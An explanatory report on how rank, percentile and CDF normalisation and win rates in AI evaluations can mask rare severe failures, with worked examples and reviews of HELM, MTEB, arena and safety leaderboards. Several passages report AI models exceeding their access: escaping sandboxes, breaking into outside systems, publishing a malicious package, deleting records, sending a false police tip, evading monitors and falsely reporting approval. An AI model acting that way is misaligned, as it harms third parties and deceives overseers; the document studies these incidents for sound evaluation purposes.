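# Whether rank and CDF normalisation of AI evaluation scores hides rare severe failures

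## Safety scores, percentiles and the failures a safety test looks for

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when it could do harm. According to Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such a test should measure how prone the model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to ship with it. Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests.

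Scores from different tests seldom share a unit. One test may produce a judge's rating from 1 to 10, another a sum of simulated financial damage, another a count of files an agent deleted. To compare or combine them, evaluators often keep only each result's position among the others: its rank, percentile, or value on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which is the share of results at or below it. This is called rank or CDF normalisation, and it puts every test on one scale from 0 to 1. The new scale shows which of two runs was worse but not by how much, even though safety testers are often looking for the one run in thousands that was much worse than the rest.

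### From many runs to one number

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Language models do the same task a little differently each time, so Anthropic repeats a single evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language account of one of the company's incident reports. Repeating the task gives a stable average and catches behaviour too rare to appear in a few runs.

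Engineers at Anthropic describe an evaluation harness as software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the tasks in parallel, records every step, grades the outputs and aggregates the results. Grading turns the record of a run, called its transcript, into a raw score, which is the number that a test or a judge (often another language model) gives the run before anyone normalises it. In this report a higher raw score means more harm, so the sign is reversed for the many benchmarks that score the other way. Aggregation then reduces thousands of raw scores to a summary, such as the average, the share of runs above a cut-off, or the score of the worst run.

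Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its test results, includes a summary that uses a cut-off. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on several traits, including whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The card reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, a rule quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). For this trait, the share was 43%. A transcript that scored 6 counts the same as one that scored 10. Awareness of being tested is not itself a harm, but this rule would count transcripts the same way for a harmful trait.

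So the 43% measures how often failures happen, not their severity, which is how bad the consequences are. Suppose two models each complete 10,000 runs, and harmless runs score 0. The first model fails 100 times, with a harm of 1 each time, and the second fails once, with a harm of 100. Average harm, which is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure, is 0.01 for both models. The second model's failure rate is a hundred times lower, but its worst run is a hundred times more harmful. Only the second model has produced a severe failure, meaning a run whose harm is far greater than that of ordinary bad runs.

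Some evaluators handle this by setting a severity threshold and counting the cases above it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the AI oversight lab Transluce. Severe cases of evading a monitor and of misrepresenting success each appeared in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. In some of these, agents merged code into a project without authorisation or falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved it. Such a count is more informative than a failure rate that ignores severity, but it still gives every case above the threshold the same weight.

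### Six runs on two scales

Take six runs with raw scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000.

| Run | Raw score | Rank | CDF score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 17 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2/6 | 33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3/6 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4/6 | 67 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5/6 | 83 |
| F | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 100 |

The rank is a run's position when the evaluator sorts the runs from least to most harmful. The CDF score comes from the empirical CDF, "empirical" because it rests on observed results and not on a formula:

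F̂(x) = (number of results in the reference set that score x or less) ÷ (number of results in the reference set)

The reference set is the pool against which the evaluator ranks a run or a model. Here it is the six runs themselves. Without ties, the CDF score is the rank divided by the number of runs, and the percentile is that score times 100. The raw gap between E and F is 995, but their gap on the CDF scale is 1/6, the same as the gap between A and B. If F had scored 6, the last three columns would be the same.

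A quantile is the raw score that a given share of runs does not exceed, so finding one means applying the CDF in reverse. Five runs in six score 5 or less, so the 5/6 quantile is 5, and the top quantile is 1,000. An evaluator who keeps the raw quantiles alongside the CDF scores can convert 5/6 back to 5, and 1 back to 1,000. A method that allows this conversion is quantile-preserving.

The tail is the most harmful end of the distribution, and the tail mean is the average raw score over a stated fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst third. For the worst third of the six runs, it is (5 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 502.5, while the average for all six is about 169. Finance and insurance call this quantity expected shortfall, conditional value at risk (CVaR) or tail value at risk (TVaR). The tail mean depends on how severe the scores in the tail are, whereas a quantile only marks where the tail begins.

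Run F supplies 98.5% of all the harm in the table. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are so large or so frequent that they can dominate the average in this way. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a score above x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, though some authors use that name for 1/α. Raising x tenfold makes a score above it ten times as rare when α = 1 and a hundred times as rare when α = 2, so the tail thins out more slowly when α is smaller. At α = 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and the sample average never stabilises, however many runs the evaluator adds. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change α, so the tail index doesn't measure the overall size of the scores. Six runs are too few to establish whether the scores are heavy-tailed or what α is. A single score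 of 1,000 may come from a heavy tail or from a judge's mistake.

Comparisons between models often use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model does better than the other. If a second model has harm scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the same six tasks, the first model does less harm on five of them and has a win rate of 83%, even though its average harm is about 169 and the second model's is 4.5. Win rates, ranks, percentiles and CDF scores are all relative scores, which record only a position among other results.

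### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform explains why CDF scores from unrelated tests look alike. Let X be a random quantity with a continuous CDF F, where F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Putting X into its own CDF gives F(X), which is uniform on 0 to 1, so it is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same length within that range.

For the proof, let u be any number between 0 and 1, and let x be the largest value at which F(x) = u, which exists because F is continuous. Then F(X) ≤ u exactly when X ≤ x, so the probability that F(X) ≤ u is F(x) = u, which means F(X) is uniform.

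The normalised scores have a uniform distribution whatever the shape of F, whether the original harm scores cluster together like human heights or have a Pareto tail.

Statisticians mostly use the transform to check predictions. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) describes the procedure. For each observation, they find the CDF value of the actual outcome under the distribution the model predicted, then check whether these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clumps suggest a fault in the model. When the CDF has no usable formula, they can instead use the share of random draws from the predicted distribution that are at or below the observation. This share is a CDF score with the draws as its reference set.

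An evaluator who ranks runs against one another uses the same formula, but the reference set now contains the runs under test. Six different raw scores always become 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, whatever the harms were, so an even spread is no longer evidence of anything. The values also depend on each other, since one run can move up the order only if another moves down. Tesso and Vehtari prove a related result for checks of each observation against a model fitted to all the others. Those values are dependent, the dependence is not negligible in finite samples, and standard tests that ignore it reject faulty models too rarely.

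The theorem also assumes a continuous scale, but a judge with ten possible marks produces ties. If 950 of 1,000 runs receive the lowest mark, each of those harmless runs has a CDF score of 0.95, and the other 50 are squeezed into the range between 0.95 and 1.

Ronald Fisher used the transform in 1932 to combine the results of separate significance tests, and Karl Pearson developed a similar method a year later. Forecasting work cited by Tesso and Vehtari used it as early as 1984. Rank statistics are older. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed correlating people's ranks instead of their measurements, and in 1945 the chemist Frank Wilcoxon published tests that compare two sets of measurements by rank. Such methods need few assumptions about the shape of the data, and a single extreme measurement has little effect on their results. This is useful in a laboratory, where an extreme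 measurement is often a mistake, but in a safety test it may be the failure the evaluator was looking for.

### Rare failures in practice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real examples in four categories: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The tasks were mostly innocuous, such as web searches and scientific analyses, and PyTorchKR notes that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts. A benchmark that grades only the final answer does not record the harm in a run like this, so the harm is already missing from the raw score before normalisation.

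Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. In one of them, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had gone no further. The run had minor consequences, but the same text could have wasted the time of detectives working on a real murder if it had got past the spam filter. A judge scoring the transcript would have to decide whether to grade the harm it did or the harm it could have done.

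The October cases were also "significantly less severe", in Anthropic's view, than the incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic published counts for these earlier incidents. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A fourth incident, a single run, was found in August among transcripts that search had missed. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of these for closer review, which found nothing else as serious.

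The frequency of a rare failure depends heavily on which runs are counted and what the models were doing in them. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, but counting only the 9.2 million that were examined more closely makes it one in 1.3 million. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%.

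The seven runs also differ in severity. An internal research model broke into other parties' systems and stopped when it concluded that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Suppose an evaluator sorts all these cases by harm, from the evaded page limit up to the malicious package, and gives each its CDF score. Each case then scores one equal step above the one before it. The scores can't show that one case is "significantly less severe" than another, because that phrase describes distance and a ranking records only order. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know which transcript to open first, since run F ranks highest whether it scored 6 or 1,000. Someone deciding whether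 to release the model, however, might see those two scores very differently.

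## What a rank or CDF transform keeps and what it discards

An evaluator who keeps the CDF can convert CDF scores back to raw scores, so the conversion alone does not erase the size of a severe failure. That size is lost if the evaluator discards the CDF, if a new run is more harmful than anything in the reference set, or if the evaluator averages the CDF scores. Averaging matters most for comparing models.

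### Order and the way back to raw scores

The transform never reverses the order of two runs, because if x is no larger than y, every result at or below x is also at or below y, so F(x) is no larger than F(y). In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) rely on this property to combine several metrics of a model's output. CDF normalisation removes the differences in range between the metrics and keeps the order within each one. They build each CDF from the pooled outputs of all the models being compared, so that a CDF score has the same meaning for every model.

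To get the raw scores back, the evaluator needs more than order. If F is strictly increasing, so that a larger raw score always has a larger CDF value, then no two raw scores share a CDF score and each CDF score leads back to exactly one raw score. The empirical CDF is not strictly increasing everywhere. It is a staircase, with a jump at each observed score and a flat step in between. But each different score in the reference set has its own height on the staircase, which is enough to recover the raw score of every run in the set. The rule for going back is the quantile function:

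F⁻¹(p) = the smallest raw score x for which F(x) is at least p

To use it, the evaluator only has to store the sorted raw scores and the number of runs at each one, which is a small file for a test with 1,000 runs.

Without that file, infinitely many sets of harms could have produced the same CDF scores. The introduction's six runs scored 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, and squaring those scores or taking their logarithms leaves every CDF score unchanged. If two sets of raw scores put the runs in the same order, with the same ties, some strictly increasing function turns one set into the other. The CDF scores therefore keep only the order and the ties. An evaluator may want this when a strict judge and a lenient one agree on which transcripts are worse but use the ten-point scale differently, because their CDF scores will match even though their raw scores don't.

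### Where severity drops out

The simplest way to lose information is to publish percentiles without the raw scores. Readers then can't tell how harmful run F was, although an evaluator who kept them can.

Keeping the file does not prevent information loss for new runs. Suppose the six runs are a fixed reference set and a seventh run has a raw score of 1,000,000. All six reference runs score below it, so its CDF score is 1, the same as run F's, and the quantile function converts that 1 back to 1,000. A new run with a raw score of 700 falls between E and F. Five of the six reference runs score below it, so its CDF score is 5/6, which converts back to 5. Linear interpolation between 5 and 1,000 can reduce this error by giving 700 a CDF score of about 0.95, but it can't be used above 1,000 because there is no higher reference point.

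If a new run comes from the same distribution as the N reference runs, and there are no ties, each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the most harmful. The new run therefore exceeds the whole reference set with probability 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 reference runs and 10,000 new ones, the evaluator should expect about ten new runs to be more harmful than every reference run, and all ten will score exactly 1. If the harms follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, each of those ten has a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten times as harmful as the worst reference run.

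A new model may also do things that no model in the reference set did. If an evaluator had built the reference set only from the incidents that Anthropic reported in October, the worst of those incidents and the malicious software package from the earlier, more serious incidents would both score 1. An evaluator can fix this by adding each new run to the reference set and recomputing the scores. This slightly changes the scores of the other runs, so published CDF scores go out of date.

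Averaging CDF scores loses information about severity even when the reference set covers every run. The CDF scores of the six runs have a mean of 3.5/6, or about 0.583, which the quantile function converts to a raw score of 4. The average raw score is about 169. Recovering that average requires converting each CDF score back before averaging, because the CDF shrinks the gap between 5 and 1,000.

Multiplying a raw average of 169 by six gives the total harm across the six runs, though the average doesn't show that one run did nearly all of it. If a model's six runs are ranked only against each other, multiplying the mean CDF score by six gives the sum of the ranks divided by six, which is 3.5 for any six different scores. The mean CDF score is therefore informative only if the reference set includes results from outside those runs.

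### How far one run can move the mean

Let a model have n runs with CDF scores u₁, u₂, …, uₙ against a fixed reference set. Their mean is

ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

If one of the n runs becomes more harmful, so that its CDF score rises from u to u′, the mean rises by (u′ − u)/n. This is at most 1/n, because both scores lie between 0 and 1. In a test of 1,000 runs, the mean can rise by at most 0.001, whether the run leaked one password or shut down a hospital. With raw scores x and x′, the mean rises by (x′ − x)/n, which has no upper limit unless the raw scale has one.

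If the run belongs to the reference set, moving it up also lowers the CDF scores of the runs it overtakes. In a pool of two models with n runs each, this halves the ceiling to 1/(2n), as the next calculation shows.

The ceiling also applies to scores that combine several metrics. Nitsure and colleagues combine each output's CDF values on eight metrics into a weighted geometric mean, which also lies between 0 and 1. Higher values are better in their convention, so a very bad output lowers a model's mean score, but on a test set of 5,000 examples, with the CDFs held fixed, one such output could lower it by at most 0.0002. Their main method compares models by tail means of these combined scores rather than by the ordinary mean.

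### Why a mean CDF score is a win rate in another form

When m runs from model A are pooled with n runs from model B, mid-ranks treat ties evenly by giving tied runs the average of the places they occupy. A run's CDF score is then the share of the pool that scores below it plus half the share that scores the same, including the run itself.

B's mean comes from adding up these comparisons over all of B's runs. The comparisons among B's own runs always total n²/2, because each pair of runs adds 1, whichever is worse, and each run adds ½ for its tie with itself. Only the comparisons with A depend on how harmful B is. Their total, U, is the number of pairs, one run from each model, in which B's run is more harmful, with ties counting as half. U is the statistic in Henry Mann and Donald Whitney's 1947 test for whether two sets of measurements differ.

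Dividing U by the number of pairs, mn, gives p, the probability that a random run of B is more harmful than a random run of A (again with half-credit for ties). B's mean CDF score is therefore

(U + n²/2) ÷ (n(m + n)) = (mp + n/2) ÷ (m + n)

With equal numbers of runs, this simplifies to 1/4 + p/2. B's win rate w is the probability that its run is the less harmful one, so w = 1 − p and

mean CDF score of B = 3/4 − w/2

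This relationship is linear, so either number can be calculated from the other. It also explains the halved ceiling, since one run of B can change p by at most 1/n. When two models each supply half the pool, a model's mean CDF score can range from 0.25, if it wins every comparison, to 0.75, if it loses them all.

We can check the formula on the two models from the introduction. The first has harm scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, and the second has 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first model wins 22 of the 36 possible pairs, counting ties as half, which is a win rate of 61%. The formula gives mean CDF scores of 0.444 for the first model and 0.556 for the second, and ranking the twelve runs by hand gives the same figures. The first model again looks safer, despite its much higher average harm.

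That 61% differs from the introduction's 83% for the same two models because it comes from comparing every run with every other, not just runs on the same task. An evaluator who wants only same-task comparisons can rank within each task. The better run on a task then has a CDF score of 1/4 and the worse one 3/4, and the same formula holds with the task-by-task win rate in place of w.

For k models with equal numbers of runs, a model's mean CDF score is 1/(2k) + (1 − 1/k)(1 − w̄), where w̄ is its average win rate against the others, often reported on leaderboards as the mean win rate. Nitsure and colleagues object that the mean win rate "only counts wins" and ignores how fat the harmful tail is. Because of this identity, their objection also applies to the plain average of CDF scores on any single metric.

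A model's CDF score therefore also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose lower raw scores are safer, and model X scores 2 on every run while model Y scores 1 on 60% of runs and 4 on the other 40%. Y has the lower score in 60% of comparisons with X, so Y's mean CDF score is 0.45 and X's is 0.55. Now add a third model that always scores 3. X always scores lower than the third model, but Y does so only 60% of the time, so X's mean becomes 0.37 and Y's 0.43. X now looks safer than Y, although neither model has changed. Their raw averages are 2 for X and 2.2 for Y, with or without the third model.

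### One catastrophic run in a thousand

Model A scores 1.1 on all of its 1,000 runs. Model B scores 1.0 on 999 runs and 10,000 on one. The raw averages are 1.1 for A and about 11.0 for B, so B does ten times as much harm per run.

B's 999 ordinary runs tie at the bottom of the sorted pool of 2,000 runs, so each gets a CDF score of half of 999/2,000, or 0.24975. A's 1,000 runs tie with one another above those 999, so each scores 999/2,000 plus half of 1,000/2,000, or 0.7495. B's catastrophic run is at the top and scores 0.99975. The mean scores are 0.7495 for A and 0.2505 for B.

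B looks far safer, with a win rate of 99.9% and a mean almost as low as the formula allows. The catastrophic run raised that mean only from 0.25 to 0.2505. Counting ties in full, as the ordinary CDF does, would change the two models' means to about 1.0 and 0.5 but leave the models in the same order.

If B's worst run scored 1.2 instead of 10,000, it would still be the most harmful run in the pool, so every CDF score would stay the same. But B's raw average would fall to 1.0002, making B the less harmful model by that measure too. The two models' raw averages would be equal if B's worst run scored 101. B does less total harm than A below that score and more above it, and the CDF means of 0.7495 and 0.2505 alone don't show which case applies.

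Taking the mean of only the worst 0.1% of CDF scores would help a little. B's worst run scores 0.99975 and A's scores 0.7495, so this tail mean would at least put B's worst run above A's. But the two tail means would be the same whether the worst raw score was 1.2 or 10,000, and nobody could use them to estimate the raw scores' tail index.

### Bounded raw scores hide rare failures too

Raw scores can also limit how much one run affects the mean. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one of n runs can move the mean by at most 1/n, the same limit as with ranks. On a judge's scale from 1 to 10, the limit is 9/n. A run that would score 10,000 on an open-ended scale gets a 10, so the extra severity is lost before any ranks are computed.

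The two-model example gives a different result on a bounded scale. Suppose A scores 0.11 on every run, and B scores 0.10 on 999 runs and the maximum of 1 on the last. The raw averages are 0.11 and 0.1009, so B looks safer on the raw scale too. The raw averages would favour A only if B's advantage on ordinary runs were smaller than about 0.0009.

Ranking loses especially much evidence of a rare severe failure only when the raw scale is wide enough to record its severity. For one run among n to supply half of all the harm, it must be as harmful as the other runs combined, or roughly n times as harmful as their average. With 1,000 runs, the scores must therefore span about three orders of magnitude. Simulated financial losses can easily span that range, but marks from 1 to 10 cannot. One run marked 10 among 999 marked 1 supplies only about 1% of the total.

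Tests on which most runs are harmless and score 0 need more care, because any failure is infinitely larger than the typical run. Take the two models from the introduction with the same average harm over 10,000 runs, one with 100 failures of harm 1 and the other with a single failure of harm 100. Their mean CDF scores are about 0.5025 and 0.4975, a gap half as large as the gap between their failure rates. The mean CDF score on such a test is essentially the failure rate on a different scale. It misleads here because the second model's failure is a hundred times as harmful as each of the first model's. If every failure scored between 0.5 and 1, the average harm would be between half the failure rate and the full rate, and ranking would discard much less information about severity.

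Nitsure and colleagues provide some evidence on a bounded measure. They had five open models complete toxic and harmless prompts, about 200,000 completions per model, and scored the results with the Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They then ranked the models twice, first by using the scores on each toxicity metric separately and combining the resulting rankings, and then by using the pooled CDF scores. Both methods put the five models in the same order under a comparison that gives extra weight to the worst outputs.

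This agreement can't reveal much about catastrophic failures, because the separate rankings used negative logarithms of the toxicity probabilities as scores. This scale spreads out the harmless texts and squeezes the toxic ones together. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 are 2.3 apart on it, while 0.5 and 1 are only 0.7 apart, so the harmful end had no long tail for the CDF to flatten. The logarithm made no difference to the CDF scores themselves, because it doesn't change the order.

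### Ranking runs, tasks or final averages

People who report "ranks" may have ranked single runs, models on each task, or the models' final averages. The later the ranking happens, the more a severe failure in one run can influence the outcome.

Each model's 1,000 runs can be divided into 100 tasks with ten runs each. An evaluator can then average the ten raw scores on each task and compare which model, A or B, did less harm. On the task with the catastrophic run, B's average is 1,000.9 against 1.1 for A, so B loses that task and wins the other 99. If that run had scored 1.2, B's average would have been 1.02 and B would have won all 100. Averaging first therefore makes severity count, but only up to a point. B loses the task once its worst run exceeds 2.0, and further harm makes no difference.

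An evaluator who ranks only the final averages lets the catastrophic run decide the order:

| What the evaluator ranks | If B's worst run scores 1.2 | If B's worst run scores 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | B looks safer (mean CDF score 0.2505 against 0.7495) | B looks safer (0.2505 against 0.7495) |
| Models on each of 100 tasks | B wins 100 tasks | B wins 99 tasks |
| Final averages | B ranks first (1.0002 against 1.1) | A ranks first (1.1 against 11.0) |

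Ranking the averages still discards the margin between the models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. These rates become ranks of 1, 2 and 3, or CDF scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

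The scores ranked first and second differ by 0.2 percentage points, while those ranked second and third differ by 35.7. Over 1,000 independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference between the top two rates would be about 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce the 0.2-point gap. A reader who sees only the ranks might choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5 because of noise, or assume that Mythos 5 is a close third.

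Reporting the three percentages instead of the three ranks would keep this information and take up no more room. But like any failure rate, the percentages do not measure severity, because reading one stray file counts the same as using an administrator's password.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that separates some of these cases. Siren gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, the results distinguish between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Unjustified use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.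 A ranking of these models would put Mythos 5.1 one place from Mythos 5 and one place from the worst of the newer models, although its rate is about half that of Mythos 5 and about eight times that of the newer model.

The newer models also reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. If an evaluator ranked only those models, separately for each behaviour, rank 1 would correspond to a rate of 21% for this behaviour and 0.6% for the other.

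## Which AI evaluations score by rank, win rate or percentile

Leaderboards that compare models' capabilities often use relative scores. Safety scoreboards from Stanford, Scale AI, LibrAI and MLCommons mostly average harm scores or count harmful answers instead, and rank the models only at the end. A severe failure can still change that ranking if the raw scale is wide enough to record its severity.

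### How Stanford's HELM moved from win rates to averages

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has used both win rates and average scores. Its original benchmark, released in November 2022, ordered models by mean win rate. *HELM Arabic* (2025), one of its last leaderboards, reports each model's average score across seven Arabic-language benchmarks.

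The original results were in units that don't average well. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example with 0.571 for exact match, 0.221 for calibration error and 0.147 for running time. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, so higher is better. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. Lower is better for both calibration error and running time. The average of the three numbers, 0.313, is not a meaningful score.

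A win rate needs no common unit. HELM averaged a model's results on each scenario, which is a collection of test questions with its own metric, and then counted how many of the other models did worse. For S scenarios and k models, the mean win rate of model i is

MWRᵢ = (1/S) × Σₛ (number of models that i beats on scenario s) ÷ (k − 1)

HELM ranked models rather than single answers, and its reference set was the other models on the leaderboard. One terrible answer could lower a model's average on a scenario and make it lose some wins there, but at most k − 1, where k is the number of models compared.

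In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues kept this method for a smaller version of the benchmark in 2023. They considered a plain average, which is easier to understand, but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". One scenario used BLEU-4, which scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a reference translation, while others used exact match. They also noted the method's main drawback, that readers can't interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models were compared.

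Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM Research showed in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that this drawback had practical consequences. They analysed HELM's scores for 37 models on 16 core scenarios and found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first. They also redrew the 16 scenarios at random 1,000 times, to imitate other equally reasonable choices of test. Neighbouring models at the top swapped places in 22% of the redraws, or 14% when the team treated each dataset as a separate scenario. These swaps are weaker evidence against win rates than the first finding, because a new choice of tests can also reorder plain averages, while removing a model can't.

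In March 2025 Stanford CRFM dropped the mean win rate for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because the win rate depends on the set of models compared and can change when small score differences reverse two ranks. The new leaderboard averages scores from five scenarios. Four already had scores between 0 and 1, and Stanford rescaled the fifth, a judge's mark from 1 to 10, to the same range. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because it scored high on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Other models led on the remaining four scenarios. Under a win rate, the size of Gemini's lead in mathematics would not have counted.

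HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Stanford published every score for eleven models on five tests with very long documents, so anyone can work out the win rates. On these tests a higher score means a better answer. Counting ties as half a win, the top five by average score compare as follows:

| Model | Mean score | Place by mean score | Mean win rate | Place by win rate |
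|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick trade places depending on whether they are ranked by win rate or average score. Head to head, Maverick wins three of the five tests, but one of those wins is by only 0.161 to 0.160, on a summarisation test. GPT-4.1 mini wins the other two by 0.04 and 0.09. The win rate counts all five results equally, whereas the average reflects GPT-4.1 mini's larger margins.

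The win rates also depend on which models are included. If Stanford had left out Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which has the seventh-best average, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second place with win rates of 0.69. Maverick beats Flash Lite on all five tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash beats it on only four, so removing Flash Lite lowers Maverick's win rate more. The models' average scores would stay the same.

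Averaging the scores gives the multiple-choice test far more influence on the ranking than the summarisation test, although nobody chose that weighting. Multiple-choice scores run from 0.72 to 0.97, a range nearly four times as wide as the summarisation test's 0.110 to 0.176. Win rates give each test the same weight, which is still a reason to use them when the units differ.

Stanford's later leaderboards kept using averages, and HELM is unlikely to change again. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project went into maintenance on June 1, 2026, and its volunteer maintainers will not add new evaluations to the leaderboards.

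### Borda counts and arena votes

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) still orders models by relative score. It tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or cluster the texts by meaning. *MMTEB* (2025) describes a large expansion of the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The tasks range from document retrieval to following instructions, so their scores measure very different things.

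MTEB uses a Borda count, a voting method in which each task acts as a voter. In its usual form, a model earns one point on a task for every other model it beats there, and the model with the most points comes first. Dividing a model's points by the number of tasks and by the number of other models gives its mean win rate, so the two methods produce the same order. Like HELM's win rate, the Borda count ranks each model against the others once per task, after the benchmark has scored the model's work on that task.

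CodeSOTA's *Embeddings* (2026), a third-party tracker, reproduced the top of the multilingual table in October 2026. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b was second, with an average of 69.46 over all tasks, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B was third, with 70.58. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also scored higher in the table's other three columns, which are the average over types of task, retrieval, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model can rank higher with a lower average when it beats many rivals by small margins and loses by large margins elsewhere. A user who cares about poor results on a few tasks might reasonably choose Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

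Chatbot arenas rank single answers against each other. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined data covering two million of these battles and 243 models. The reference set for each vote is one other answer. The site then converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a fixed strength and that the difference between two strengths determines how often each side wins. On the customary scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

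P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

*HUMAINE*, by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes a leaderboard based on an extension of this model that allows ties. Its main score is the number of points an AI model would be expected to earn if it were compared once with every other AI model, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. There are 27 AI models, so the maximum score is 26, and dividing the score by 26 gives a mean win rate.

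Arena ratings contain more information than ranks, since a 200-point lead differs from a 10-point lead. But the distance describes how often people prefer one model's answers, and it doesn't describe how bad the rejected answers were. If one answer in 10,000 told a user to mix bleach with ammonia, and the voter noticed, the model would lose one vote. It would also lose one vote for a dull answer. (Developers may be able to game such ratings too: *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some tested many variants privately and released only the best, though LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's figures.)

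### How safety scoreboards add up harm

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), Stanford's safety leaderboard of November 2024, scored 24 models by their mean over five benchmarks and never used win rates. The benchmarks cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Two language models judged the answers on four of them, and the fifth was multiple choice. The team put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging them. Safer models score higher, so the harm scores below are 1 minus the published ones.

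In one comparison from this work, the team ran nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and then again with text added to the requests to break through the models' safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest harm score both times, so it ranked first in both runs, but its score rose more than sixfold, from 0.019 to 0.121. A developer who saw only the ranks would not have known how much the attack had weakened the model.

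The average can also hide a rare severe failure. SimpleSafetyTests, another of the five benchmarks, has 100 prompts, so one fully harmful answer adds 0.01 to a model's score there and 0.002 to its overall score. Models such as Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request except one for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. Helping with a far more dangerous request would have moved the overall score by at most 0.002.

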